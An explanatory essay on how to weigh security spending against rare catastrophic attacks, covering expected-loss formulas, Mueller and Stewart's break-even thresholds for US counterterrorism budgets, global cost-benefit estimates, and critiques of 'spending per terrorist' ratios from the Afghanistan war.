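# Allocating Security Spending Against Rare Catastrophic Threats from Few Actors

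## The problem: few adversaries, rare attacks, very large losses

Governments and other organisations spend money to guard against deliberate harm that only a few people could do. These people rarely attack, but a single success could cause greater losses than decades of ordinary crime. The standard example is a terrorist nuclear device in a large city. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the risk analyst Howard Kunreuther asked how much it is worth paying for "a small reduction in probabilities that are already extremely low".

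Kunreuther (2002), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management in an Uncertain World*, had in mind the September 11 attacks and the anthrax scare that followed, events whose likelihood and consequences were both highly uncertain. Nine years later, in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart (2011) took up the hard question of whether added security is worth its cost. They thought the more common question, "are we safer?", was the wrong one to ask, because even one guard at one building makes a country very slightly safer, so the answer is always yes. They judged the increase in American spending after 2001 excessive.

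Allocating security spending requires estimating the expected loss without the spending and how much the spending would reduce it. The methods for making both estimates come mostly from the study of terrorism, but they apply to any adversary, meaning a person, group, state or AI system that may deliberately cause the harm.

### Expected annual loss and its three factors

Expected annual loss is the chance of each harmful event in a year times its cost, summed over all events. If a city faces a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster and a 20% yearly chance of a $50 million one, the first contributes $100 million and the second $10 million, so the expected annual loss is $110 million. The city will almost never lose that amount in a given year, because the figure is a long-run average. It lets planners compare rare disasters with frequent smaller ones on one scale.

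The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* contains the same sum for biological attacks. Each term is the probability that an attacker uses a particular agent times the expected consequence.

For deliberate attacks, analysts usually split each term further:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

RAND's 2005 monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk* defines each factor. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. It requires both intent and capability, so a group that wants to build a weapon but cannot is not a threat in this sense, and neither is a laboratory that could build one but does not want to. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage if it occurs. A car bomb is more likely to succeed at an ordinary hotel than at a fortified military base, even if attackers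 are equally likely to try both. Consequence is the expected damage from a successful attack, measured in deaths, injuries or money.

Suppose a stadium faces a 2% yearly chance of a truck-bomb attack, half of such attacks would succeed, and each success would cause $1 billion of damage. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Halving any one of the three factors cuts the risk by $5 million a year. Intelligence work and the pursuit of attackers lower the threat, barriers and detection equipment lower the vulnerability, and well-prepared emergency services lower the consequence.

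Intelligence agencies more often think of threat in terms of groups of attackers, RAND notes, because their job is to find and stop them. RAND instead measures threat by target and type of attack, which it prefers for dividing up a budget. The number of adversaries therefore enters its formula through the chance of an attack, not as a separate factor. This is partly why spending per adversary is a poor guide to the right budget.

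It also matters that the formula multiplies its terms instead of adding them. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis that Mueller and Stewart cite, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often scored potential targets by adding up to 20 points for the likelihood of attack to up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequence together. This scheme can rank a fragile and important building near the top of the list even if nobody will ever attack it, whereas the formula gives that building a risk of zero.

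Few specialists dispute the general framework, but their agreement does not supply the numbers needed to use it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviews more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature mostly defines terrorism risk by these three components. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls it a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts. However, Mueller and Stewart report that the National Academies committee had little confidence in most of the risk analyses DHS had done, except those for natural disasters.

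The threat factor in the formula can also depend on the other two, because an attacker may pick a target that is poorly defended or whose destruction would be spectacular. Multiplying the three factors is still correct as long as the analyst estimates them all for the same situation. It gives the wrong result when a new defence changes the vulnerability and the analyst keeps the old threat estimate.

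### Whether to spend, and on what

Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's cost with its value, usually in money, so it can show whether the measure is worth buying at all. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares measures by how much each delivers per dollar. The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010), an official glossary, gives the example of choosing whichever of two screening technologies costs less per contraband item detected.

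A security measure can be more cost-effective than the alternatives and still cost more than the harm it prevents. If one scanner finds a weapon for every $40 million spent and another for every $60 million, the first is more cost-effective, but it may still be a waste of money if the average weapon found would have done $1 million of harm. Mueller and Stewart accuse DHS of ranking projects for funding while avoiding finding out whether any of them was worth buying. Ranking places by risk has the same defect. They observe that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that comparison alone doesn't justify paying for tsunami defences.

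Both kinds of analysis can go wrong if they use the average benefit where they need the marginal benefit. The average benefit of a programme is the total loss it averts divided by its total cost, while the marginal benefit is the expected loss averted by the next dollar. The two differ because sensible planners buy the cheap and effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart give the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where the authorities put up warning signs before they rebuild the highway. The signs and the new road together may have a high average return even if rebuilding the road does not repay its own cost.

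Where money should go therefore depends on more than where the risk is. In RAND's hypothetical example, New York City faces more terrorism risk than Des Moines, Iowa, but it could still be right to spend the next dollar in Des Moines if New York has already bought the most effective measures or if attackers would respond to its defences by going elsewhere. RAND found that the methods and data needed to work this out did not yet exist. Until they do, it recommends allocating money roughly in proportion to risk, because places with more risk probably have more and larger opportunities to reduce it. That is a reasonable fallback for dividing a fixed sum among cities, but it doesn't help decide how large the sum should be.

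### Putting a price on deaths

To compare a security measure's benefits with its cost, an analyst has to express deaths in money. Policy analysts do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount used to price a small reduction in many people's risk of death, scaled to one death averted. In an example from DHS, a measure that lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 20 million people saves an average of 20 lives a year. At $5 million per statistical life, the benefit is $100 million a year.

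*Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024), a memorandum to DHS economists, explains that the value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, or what they demand for bearing one. Despite its name, it does not estimate what a particular person's life is worth. The memorandum recommends a value of $13.2 million for analyses in 2023 dollars, which puts a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $132. Most estimates come from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys that ask people what they would pay for more safety.

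DHS takes its value of a statistical life from the Department of Transportation (DOT), which raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

A price for small risks can apply to a catastrophe because an enormous event can still be a small risk to each person. If an attack that would kill a million Americans has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the average resident faces a yearly risk of about 3 in 100,000, which is within the range that studies of such prices cover. The price fits less well for people who live in the most likely target, whose risk is well above the average, and it leaves out whatever a society loses beyond the sum of individual deaths. Houser and Sunstein warn against treating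 the totals as the only test of a regulation. Some statutes require or forbid a rule regardless of the totals, and considerations such as fairness and human dignity may have no price.

### What sets these threats apart

Slovic and Weber (2002) distinguish natural extreme events, which they describe as "games against nature", from those that follow technological failure or human error, such as the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters. They treat terrorism as a further kind of hazard, which differs from the others because it is intentional. DHS uses the term "adaptive risk" for threats that people cause on purpose, since people, unlike natural hazards, can change their behavior in response to the defender's actions.

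Intent alone does not separate terrorism from ordinary crime, because burglars also intend harm. But there are many burglars, and the long record of burglaries lets police and insurers estimate next year's losses fairly well, with no single burglary dominating the total.

A catastrophic attack can involve very few people. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate by the former intelligence officer Marc Sageman that al-Qaeda's core had fewer than 150 people. They argue at length that officials exaggerated what such people could do, but concede that a very small group, or even one person, can carry out a highly destructive attack, so a small number of terrorists "does not mean there is no problem".

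Even estimates of the number of adversaries can be badly wrong. Soon after September 2001, intelligence estimates of the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States ran as high as 5,000. By 2005, after years of searching, the FBI and other agencies reported that they had not found a single true sleeper cell there.

The yearly chance of an attack is harder still to estimate. RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three factors, since intelligence, history and expert judgment support only crude estimates of it. Vulnerability is easier to study, because engineers can use much the same methods they apply to space flight and nuclear reactors to examine how a building or a power plant would withstand a given attack.

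Mueller and Stewart try to make up for the shortage of data by using insurance prices. In 2009 the median terrorism premium on a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year. They reason that if the premium covers the expected loss, insurers must have put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000 a year. This evidence is useful because insurers have their own money at stake, but it has two limits. Most insurers excluded terrorism from their policies after 2001 and came back only once the federal government offered reinsurance, so their prices may not reflect the largest attacks. And an attack somewhere in the country can be fairly likely even if an attack on any one building is very unlikely.

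Losses from attacks are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the total. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, a successful attack can cost tens of millions of dollars, the attacks of September 11 cost about $200 billion, and a nuclear explosion in a dense city could conceivably cost $5 trillion. If the nuclear case has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, it alone adds $5 billion to the expected annual loss, as much as fifty attacks of $100 million every year. At one in ten thousand, it adds $500 million. An analyst could not determine from any historical record which of those two probabilities is right.

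Deliberate catastrophes, like storms and earthquakes, have heavy tails, and the worst case accounts for most of the expected loss. They are especially hard to budget for because there have also been too few attacks to pin down the probability of the worst case, and the few people who determine that probability can react to the defences.

### A running example

In a simple example with invented numbers, a country faces 100 adversaries. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, and each attack would cost $1 trillion, counting deaths, damage and economic disruption. If deaths made up the entire loss, $1 trillion would correspond to about 70,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's current value for preventing a death.

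The expected annual loss is 100 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $100 billion. The 0.1% already combines threat and vulnerability. For example, it could be a 0.2% chance that an adversary tries and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds.

If the adversaries act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is about 9.5%, and the chance of a decade with none is more than one in three. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the country's estimate was too high.

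The government now considers a security programme that costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk, either by stopping plots earlier or by limiting the damage. The programme averts $50 billion of expected loss a year, for a net gain of $30 billion and an average return of $2.50 per dollar spent, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test. A rival programme that averted $60 billion for the same $20 billion would be more cost-effective, and the government should choose the rival if it can have only one.

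Even with that average, part of the programme may cost more than it saves. Suppose the first $10 billion averts $42 billion in losses and the second $10 billion averts only $8 billion. The programme as a whole is still well worth having, but the country would be $2 billion a year better off with a budget of $10 billion.

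## Break-even analysis: how many attacks must a budget prevent?

Estimating expected annual loss requires the probability of an attack, and nobody has a reliable one for catastrophic attacks. Break-even analysis avoids this problem by starting with the cost of a measure and calculating how many attacks, or how much risk, it must avert to repay that cost. Readers can then judge whether the result is plausible.

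Mueller and Stewart start from the benefit of a security measure:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss per attack × reduction in risk

The probability is the one that would apply without the measure. The reduction in risk is the share of the expected loss that the measure removes, either by stopping attacks or by limiting their damage. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and rearranging gives the break-even point:

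attacks per year = cost per year ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

If the answer is above one, it is a number of attacks a year and no longer a probability.

In the running example, a programme costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk of attacks that cost $1 trillion each. It breaks even at 20 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.04 attacks a year, which is one every 25 years. The estimated rate is one every ten years, so the programme passes. Someone who doubts that estimate can still accept the programme if they think such an attack would happen at least once every 25 years.

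### What the United States added after 2001

The best-known use of the method is Mueller and Stewart's study of American domestic counterterrorism. They ask whether the increase in spending after September 11, 2001 was worth it, and take the earlier spending as given. By 2009 the increase came to $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars: $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion in intelligence work directed at the homeland, and $10 billion in spending by state and local governments.

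They also add up a wider bill for the decade, which comes to more than $1 trillion.

| Extra cost since September 2001, in billions of 2010 dollars | 2009 | 2001–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | 50 | 360 |
| Federal intelligence | 15 | 110 |
| State and local governments | 10 | 110 |
| Private security spending | 10 | 110 |
| Terrorism insurance premiums | 4 | 40 |
| Passenger delays at airport screening | 10 | 100 |
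| Road deaths among people who drive to avoid airport delays | 3 | 32 |
| Lost output and consumer welfare | 30 | 245 |
| Total | 132 | 1,107 |

The table leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion in 2009 alone. It also omits some 2,300 extra road deaths up to the end of 2003, which occurred because fear of flying and extra screening led more people to drive. Smaller omissions include the fuel that airliners burn to carry heavier cockpit doors. A few omitted items are speculative, such as Mueller and Stewart's suggestion that the government might have limited the damage from Hurricane Katrina if it had not been preoccupied with terrorism.

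The break-even calculation uses only the $75 billion of extra government spending. This makes the spending easier to justify, because using the full $132 billion for 2009 would raise every threshold by about three-quarters.

### From 1,667 attacks a year to 150

Mueller and Stewart also need a figure for how much risk the new spending removed. They assume that the security measures already in place before the attacks, together with a more watchful public, cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending cut it by another 45 percentage points, for a total reduction of 95%. They chose these assumptions to be generous to the new spending.

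For attacks that cost $100 million each, the break-even point is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day. For attacks that cost $1 billion each, it is 167 a year, or nearly one every two days. The table below gives the break-even thresholds for a range of losses. The last column shows how many attacks the new spending itself would have to stop, which is $75 billion divided by the loss per attack.

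| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks that would happen with no security measures | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small successful attack | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear device in a port | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 13 years |
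| $5 trillion | Nuclear device at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

The 2011 article confuses the two columns of thresholds when it describes 1,667 as the number of attacks that the new spending would have to prevent. On the article's own assumptions, the older measures and public vigilance would stop about 833 of those attacks, the new spending would stop 750, and 83 would succeed. Stopping 750 attacks of $100 million each would repay the $75 billion.

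Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, separate the number of attacks that would have to be in prospect from the number the new spending would have to stop. They also change the assumptions slightly, crediting the older measures with 45 percentage points of risk reduction and the new spending with 50. Their main example is now the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds. They put its cost at about $500 million, partly because the hunt for the bombers disrupted business in the city for days. For the new spending to break even, 300 such attacks a year would have to be in prospect, and the spending would have to stop 150 of them. For attacks on the scale of the London bombings, the figures are 30 and 15 a year. For attacks on the scale of September 11, they are three every four years and about one every three years.

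Mueller repeats these thresholds in *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022), a chapter in a policy handbook from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Most of the fall from 1,667 to 150 comes from using a larger attack as the unit, and the rest from counting only the attacks that the new money must stop. The fall does not mean that he and Stewart had come to view the spending more favorably.

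The same chapter concludes that domestic counterterrorism would have to save about 4,800 lives a year to be worthwhile, if each life saved from terrorism is valued at $15 million, a figure based on a study for DHS. An earlier edition, the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers*, gets this number by dividing the $72 billion of domestic spending in 2016 by $15 million. Mueller reports that since 2001, Islamist terrorists have killed about five people a year in the United States, and far-right and racist terrorists have killed seven or eight.

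Other authors get larger totals by changing the inputs. In *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11* (2011), the security technologist Bruce Schneier divides $100 billion a year by $10 million per life to get 10,000 lives a year. The Cato Institute's *Counterterrorism Spending* counts foreign as well as domestic spending and gets 11,796 lives a year.

Thresholds in lives are easy to grasp, but they count only deaths, which matters a great deal for the largest attacks. Mueller and Stewart attribute only $20 billion of September 11's roughly $200 billion cost to lives lost, and the rest to physical damage and lost economic output. Saving 4,800 lives a year would require stopping more than one and a half attacks on that scale annually. When the calculation includes all losses, stopping one every three years is enough to break even.

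### Cockpit doors, air marshals, body scanners and the FBI

Analysts can also apply the same formula to a single measure, which gives a more useful result for someone deciding what to buy or cancel. In *Fear and budgets*, Stewart and Mueller (2015) find hardened cockpit doors extremely cost-effective, full-body scanners "marginal at best" and air marshals a waste of money. In their 2014 article, they also approve of the programme that trains volunteer pilots and other flight crew to carry guns. According to the Cato chapter, protecting an ordinary office building would be worth the cost only if a sizable attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it is now.

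The scanners and the air marshals each cost about $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller argue that they remove very little risk beyond what other measures already remove. Passengers and crew, for instance, overpowered both the man who tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe in 2001 and the one who hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Suppose air marshals remove 1% of the risk of an attack that would cost $200 billion. To repay $1.2 billion a year, there would have to be one such attack every 20 months without them. If they removed 10% of the risk, one every 17 years would be enough.

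Policing does better by this measure. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, more than on its criminal division. Mueller and Stewart assume that this work reduces the risk by 90%. The budget then pays for itself if the Bureau stops about six attacks a year like the Boston bombing, six or seven a decade like the London bombings, or one every 60 years on the scale of September 11. If the FBI reduces the risk by only 50%, an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise have to occur about every 33 years for the budget to break even.

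Whether the FBI passes the break-even test depends on how one views September 11. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find one such attack every 60 years plausible enough to justify the money. Others will treat September 11 as an aberration, since it killed about seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack. But Mueller and Stewart are confident that the FBI is a better buy than air marshals and scanners, which together cost nearly as much. Agents can investigate any kind of plot and move quickly to new ones, while a body scanner can only find weapons and explosives being carried onto an aircraft.

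Even within policing, the returns vary with the target. Stewart and Mueller estimate that full surveillance of one suspect costs about A$8 million a year. If surveillance were certain to prevent an attack costing A$500 million, it would break even when the suspect had a 1.6% chance of attacking within the year. Few suspects are likely to be that dangerous. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) report that American agencies follow up more than 5,000 tips a day, and estimate that at most one in 10,000 is genuine. An agency that watched everybody it had a tip about would spend almost all its money on false alarms.

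### The Department of Homeland Security's own analysis

DHS could have run this kind of calculation itself, but when Mueller and Stewart searched its reports, they found only one published reference to a numerical estimate of risk reduction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked DHS for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. DHS agreed that the study would be useful but declined to do it because of the burden on its resources.

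Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of "probability neglect", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for focusing on a bad outcome and ignoring how unlikely it is. For example, they say DHS adds likelihood to consequences and ranks risks without measuring them. Adding the two can leave a less important target unprotected even if an attack on it is certain. They also criticize officials for planning around worst cases, exaggerating what terrorists can do, and calling infrastructure "critical" when its loss would be a minor inconvenience.

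The strongest independent support for their complaint comes from the National Research Council's 2010 review of six DHS models and processes. The review committee judged the methods for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art and backed by extensive data. It found none of the other methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. It repeated an earlier panel's advice that DHS should stop using its bioterrorism model for decisions until it had corrected the model's faults. It also found that DHS's grant programmes mostly used population counts as a proxy for risk.

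However, the review also gives reasons to be careful with Mueller and Stewart's method. The committee rejected calculating terrorism risk by simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence when the three depend on one another. It recommended models in which the probability of attack changes in response to defences, whereas a break-even calculation compares the cost with a fixed rate of attacks. The committee also doubted that analysts could put terrorism and natural disasters on a single scale, and warned DHS against relying too heavily on numbers. It was more optimistic about comparing ways to reduce risk, which is closer to what Mueller and Stewart do when they compare the FBI with air marshals.

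### How much the thresholds prove

The most obvious weakness of break-even analysis is that someone has to assume how much risk the spending removes. For the $75 billion increase, this assumption matters less than one might expect. Mueller and Stewart calculate that for the increase to break even, 1,500 attacks like the Boston bombing would otherwise have to occur each year if the spending removes 10% of the risk, 300 if it removes 50%, and 150 if it removes all of it. Even the lowest figure means an attack every two or three days.

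A finding that spending fails the break-even test is more convincing when the assumptions favor the spending, while a finding that it passes is less convincing. Assuming that the FBI removes 90% of the risk makes its budget easier to justify, so a reader who concludes that the budget passes needs some evidence that the true figure is close to 90%.

A second difficulty is that the calculation treats the $75 billion as a whole, so it cannot separate the good investments from the waste. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that some measures may be cost-effective, and they expect the cheap and effective ones to come first. They cite a study of security in shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while costly bag searches at the entrances cut it by 15%. This suggests that the last dollars of the increase reduced risk less than the average dollar did,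 but an analyst has to estimate each measure's marginal benefit to find where spending should have stopped.

The choice of attack affects the threshold far more than either of these. Going from an attack that costs $100 million to one that costs $5 trillion lowers the threshold 50,000-fold, whereas going from 10% to 100% effectiveness lowers it only tenfold. Stating the threshold in mid-sized attacks can therefore make a sound budget look unjustified. The programme in the running example is well worth its cost because it is meant to prevent a $1 trillion attack that the country expects once a decade. But if the threshold is stated in attacks like the Boston bombing, the programme would break even only if the country expected 80 a year, far more than any country outside a war zone expects.

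Real budgets guard against attacks of many sizes, so the fairest test is to add up the expected losses from all of them. If the $75 billion removes 45% of the risk, it breaks even when the expected annual loss without any security measures is about $167 billion. Suppose that, without those measures, the expected annual losses were $1 billion from ten $100 million attacks, $5 billion from one London-sized attack, $20 billion from a 10% chance of another September 11, and $50 billion from a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion in New York. The total would be $76 billion, and the spending would prevent losses worth less than half its cost. The result depends mostly on the chance of the nuclear attack, which is the hardest of these probabilities to estimate. If it were 3% instead of 1%, the total would be $176 billion and the spending would more than break even.

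Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, since most homeland security spending goes on far smaller threats. This is a good argument against the budget they examined, because guarding office buildings does little to stop a nuclear bomb. For the same reason, the $75 billion could not be credited with removing 45% of the nuclear risk. But the argument does not show that the country should spend less in total, since a large programme aimed at the nuclear threat could still pass the break-even test.

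Another objection is that people dread terrorism more than other dangers, so preventing it is worth more. The study for DHS recommended valuing lives lost to terrorism at about twice the usual figure. Mueller and Stewart prefer to use the ordinary value and count each attack's economic and psychological effects separately, because these vary widely. For example, a gunman killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009 without causing widespread fear or much economic harm. They also argue that officials should be roughly neutral toward risk when spending public money, as the government's budget guidance recommends. Doubling the value of lives would raise the estimated cost of September 11 by only about 10%, though it would make much more difference for an attack in which deaths made up most of the losses.

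### Sandler, Arce and Enders on the worldwide bill

In *The Challenge of Terrorism*, Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008) reached similar conclusions by estimating benefits directly. They wrote it for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that asks economists to compare the returns from tackling different global problems. They studied transnational terrorism, in which the attackers, victims or intended audience come from more than one country. Such attacks killed an average of 420 people a year between 1968 and 2006.

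They compared five options: continuing existing policies, strengthening defences, taking more offensive action, cooperating more closely across borders, and adopting foreign policies that would cause less resentment. Most of the benefit was economic output that countries would avoid losing. They put the harm to people at only about $70 million a year, because they valued each lost year of healthy life at $5,000 at most. That implies less than $100,000 per death, a tiny fraction of the value that American agencies use.

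Sandler and colleagues report that using rich countries' values for life would not change their conclusions, and a rough check supports them. Even at $15 million per death, 420 deaths a year come to $6.3 billion. Because most countries do not publish their counterterrorism spending, the team estimated the worldwide total in nine ways, with results from $63 billion to $208 billion a year. The $6.3 billion is a tenth of even the lowest estimate.

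Their first three options all cost much more than they gained. According to a newspaper summary reproduced in Schneier's *Cost/Benefit of Terrorism Security* (2008), continuing existing policies cost at least ten times as much as it gained, offensive action such as invading Afghanistan at least eight times, and stronger defences at least 3.5 times. An article published by NATO (2008) gives the calculation behind the last ratio. Raising defensive spending by 25% would cost $75 billion over five years. If attacks also fell by 25%, which the article describes as extremely unlikely, the world would save about $21 billion, or less than 30 cents for each dollar spent. Only international cooperation and changes in foreign policy seemed likely to repay their costs, mainly because they would be cheap, but both would be politically difficult to achieve.

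These ratios look more precise than the evidence behind them. Sandler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how much terrorism there would have been under a different policy. Bauhoff (2008), in *Cost-effectiveness of anti-terrorist spending*, doubted that anyone could defend such estimates for a problem this large, and noted that the calculation seemed to leave out psychological stress among the wider public. The calculation also estimates future losses from past attacks, which include September 11 but no nuclear attack, so it is little help in deciding whether to pay for protection against one.

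### The objection that cost-benefit analysis is only defensive

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, makes a more fundamental objection in Opinio Juris' *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He argues that American leaders disagree so deeply about how to fight terrorism that they fall back on measures nobody could oppose, such as metal detectors at airports. Cost-benefit analysis suits these politics, he says, because it measures the value of preventing one feared event at a time. He calls the result "relentlessly tactical", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt. In his view, a government that wants to get ahead of its enemies needs a strategy, and must treat them as opponents, not as a natural hazard like lightning.

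The formula applies beyond defence, however, because arresting plotters or destroying a training camp can reduce risk just as installing a barrier can. Mueller and Stewart's results favour FBI investigations over passive measures such as scanners. Sandler and colleagues, who included the invasion of Afghanistan among the policies they assessed, found that the campaign against al-Qaeda reduced transnational terrorism for about two years, but at a cost far greater than the benefit. Mueller and Stewart also consider whether counterterrorism spending might pay for itself by reducing the political pressure for an expensive war. They accept that this is possible in principle, but point out that after 2001 the United States paid for both counterterrorism and war.

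Anderson's criticism of how analysts usually apply the method is stronger. A campaign that breaks up an organisation may prevent many different attacks over many years, including some that nobody has thought of, and an analyst who works through a list of known scenarios will miss part of that benefit. The analyst will also miss the harm from any new attacks that the campaign provokes, which Sandler and colleagues warn may happen. Estimating either effect requires predicting how adversaries will respond, which a break-even threshold does not include.

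## Spending per adversary: what the ratio leaves out

Other critics of security spending divide a budget by the number of people it is meant to stop, and treat a very large result as a sign of waste. This per-adversary ratio depends on the number of attackers, whereas break-even thresholds are based on the number of attacks. The ratio became popular during the war in Afghanistan, when the United States was spending tens of billions of dollars a year and its own officials said hardly any al-Qaeda members were left in the country.

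### From $300 million to $5 billion per terrorist

On December 1, 2009, President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, at a cost of $30 billion a year. He did not mention that, according to American intelligence officials, only about 100 al-Qaeda fighters remained there. *President Obama's Secret* (ABC News, 2009) reported that number the next day and calculated that, with 100,000 troops in the country at a cost of $30 billion a year, the United States would commit 1,000 soldiers and $300 million a year to each fighter.

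The calculation was revived in June 2010, after CIA director Leon Panetta said in a television interview that there were "maybe 50 to 100, maybe less" al Qaeda members in Afghanistan. All Things Counterterrorism's *Recycling the AQ numbers* (2010) pairs his estimate with a similar one from the previous October, when General James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, put the maximum at 100 and said they had no bases and no ability to launch attacks on the United States or its allies. This time, however, bloggers took up the number. The website Think Progress worked out that there were 1,000 American troops per member. The blogger emptywheel's *We Spend $1 Billion/Year Fighting Each al Qaeda Member in Afghanistan* multiplied this by $1 million, the approximate yearly cost of keeping one soldier there on top of salary and existing equipment.

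A week later the journalist Fareed Zakaria gave the same figure on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2010), dividing the war's $100 billion cost for the year by the 100 al-Qaeda members in Afghanistan. He added that more than 100 NATO soldiers had died there in the previous month, more than one for each al-Qaeda member.

The ABC News article first gives $30 billion as the cost of the 30,000 extra troops, then uses it as the cost of all 100,000. At $1 million per soldier, the whole force would have cost $100 billion, so the ratio should have been $1 billion per adversary from the start, and the war's cost did not triple between December and June.

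In *Terrorism Arithmetic*, the former CIA officer Philip Giraldi (2012) calculated spending of $5 billion per terrorist. He used a much larger budget, the combined growth since 2001 in federal spending on defence, intelligence and homeland security.

| | Yearly spending | Adversaries | Spending per adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, 2009 | $30 billion, the cost of the extra troops | About 100 al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan | $300 million |
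| emptywheel and CNN, 2010 | $100 billion, the cost of the whole war | About 100 al-Qaeda members in Afghanistan | $1 billion |
| Giraldi, 2012 | $500 billion, the growth in federal security spending | About 100 terrorists anywhere who want to attack the United States directly | $5 billion |

All three calculations use the number 100, but Giraldi's 100 are different people from the others'. Some also disputed the count for Afghanistan. Bill Roggio, the editor of Long War Journal, argued in its article *The 'only 50 to 100' al Qaeda in Afghanistan fallacy* (2010) that Kunar province alone might contain about 100 al-Qaeda fighters, and that the distinction between al-Qaeda and its allies was breaking down. One commander he named belonged more or less to both al-Qaeda and the Taliban. According to The Washington Times (2010), Roggio put the national total at about 1,000, and a military intelligence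 source said commanders believed it was at least 600. The war's cost per al-Qaeda member ranges from $100 million if there were 1,000 members to $2 billion if there were 50.

Later events gave the doubters some support. Long War Journal's *Don't trust estimates of Al Qaeda's strength in Afghanistan* (2020) recounts that the official estimate stayed at 50 to 100 until October 2015, when American and Afghan forces raided two camps in Kandahar province and killed or captured more than 150 al-Qaeda fighters. The military then raised its estimate to 100 to 300. The Long War Journal opposed withdrawal, and fighters found in 2015 may not have been there in 2010. Still, a single operation accounted for more fighters than the official estimate for the whole country, so that estimate was a poor basis for a ratio.

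### How supporters of the war replied

Most defenders of the war accepted the low count but denied that it mattered. An administration official told ABC News that the extra troops would squeeze al-Qaeda between Afghanistan and Pakistan and keep it from regaining a safe haven. Some analysts thought the fighters' numbers mattered less than their ability to train and influence the Taliban. One former intelligence official said a hundred real operatives with a haven could do a lot of damage.

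Arkedis (2009), in *Understanding the Threat from al Qaeda*, made the fullest case of this kind. He granted that the group had shrunk to perhaps 100 members, mostly in Pakistan, and probably could not carry out another September 11 for the time being. But it had spent five years planning the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa and two years planning September 11, so a few quiet years did not show that it had given up. Arkedis argued that it needed a haven along the Afghan border to prepare an attack that large, and that the war could permanently deny it one.

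Others disputed how much a haven helped terrorists. A piece in Small Wars Journal argued that al-Qaeda's Afghan bases had been "a convenience, not a necessity", because terrorists can hold meetings and make phone calls almost anywhere. It also argued that nobody had made a persuasive case that the September 11 attacks would have failed without the bases.

The defence analyst Stephen Biddle also gave the haven argument little weight, although he supported the war. In his Senate testimony, *Assessing the Case for War in Afghanistan* (2009), he pointed out that al-Qaeda could move to Yemen, Somalia or many other weak states, and that the United States did not have enough troops to occupy them all. His main argument concerned Pakistan and did not depend on how many al-Qaeda members were in Afghanistan. Pakistan had nuclear weapons and an Islamist insurgency of its own. He argued that a Taliban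 victory in Afghanistan would make the collapse of Pakistan's government more likely, and he considered that collapse the most likely way for al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon.

### Five assumptions behind the ratio

None of the people who calculated the ratio explained how a large result proves that a budget is too large. The inference seems to need five assumptions:

1. Expected harm is proportional to the number of adversaries.
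2. The spending does not change that number.
3. The cost of defence rises in proportion to the number of adversaries.
4. The money serves no other purpose.
5. If the average cost per adversary is high, the last dollar is wasted.

Each of these can be true in a particular case, but none is true in general.

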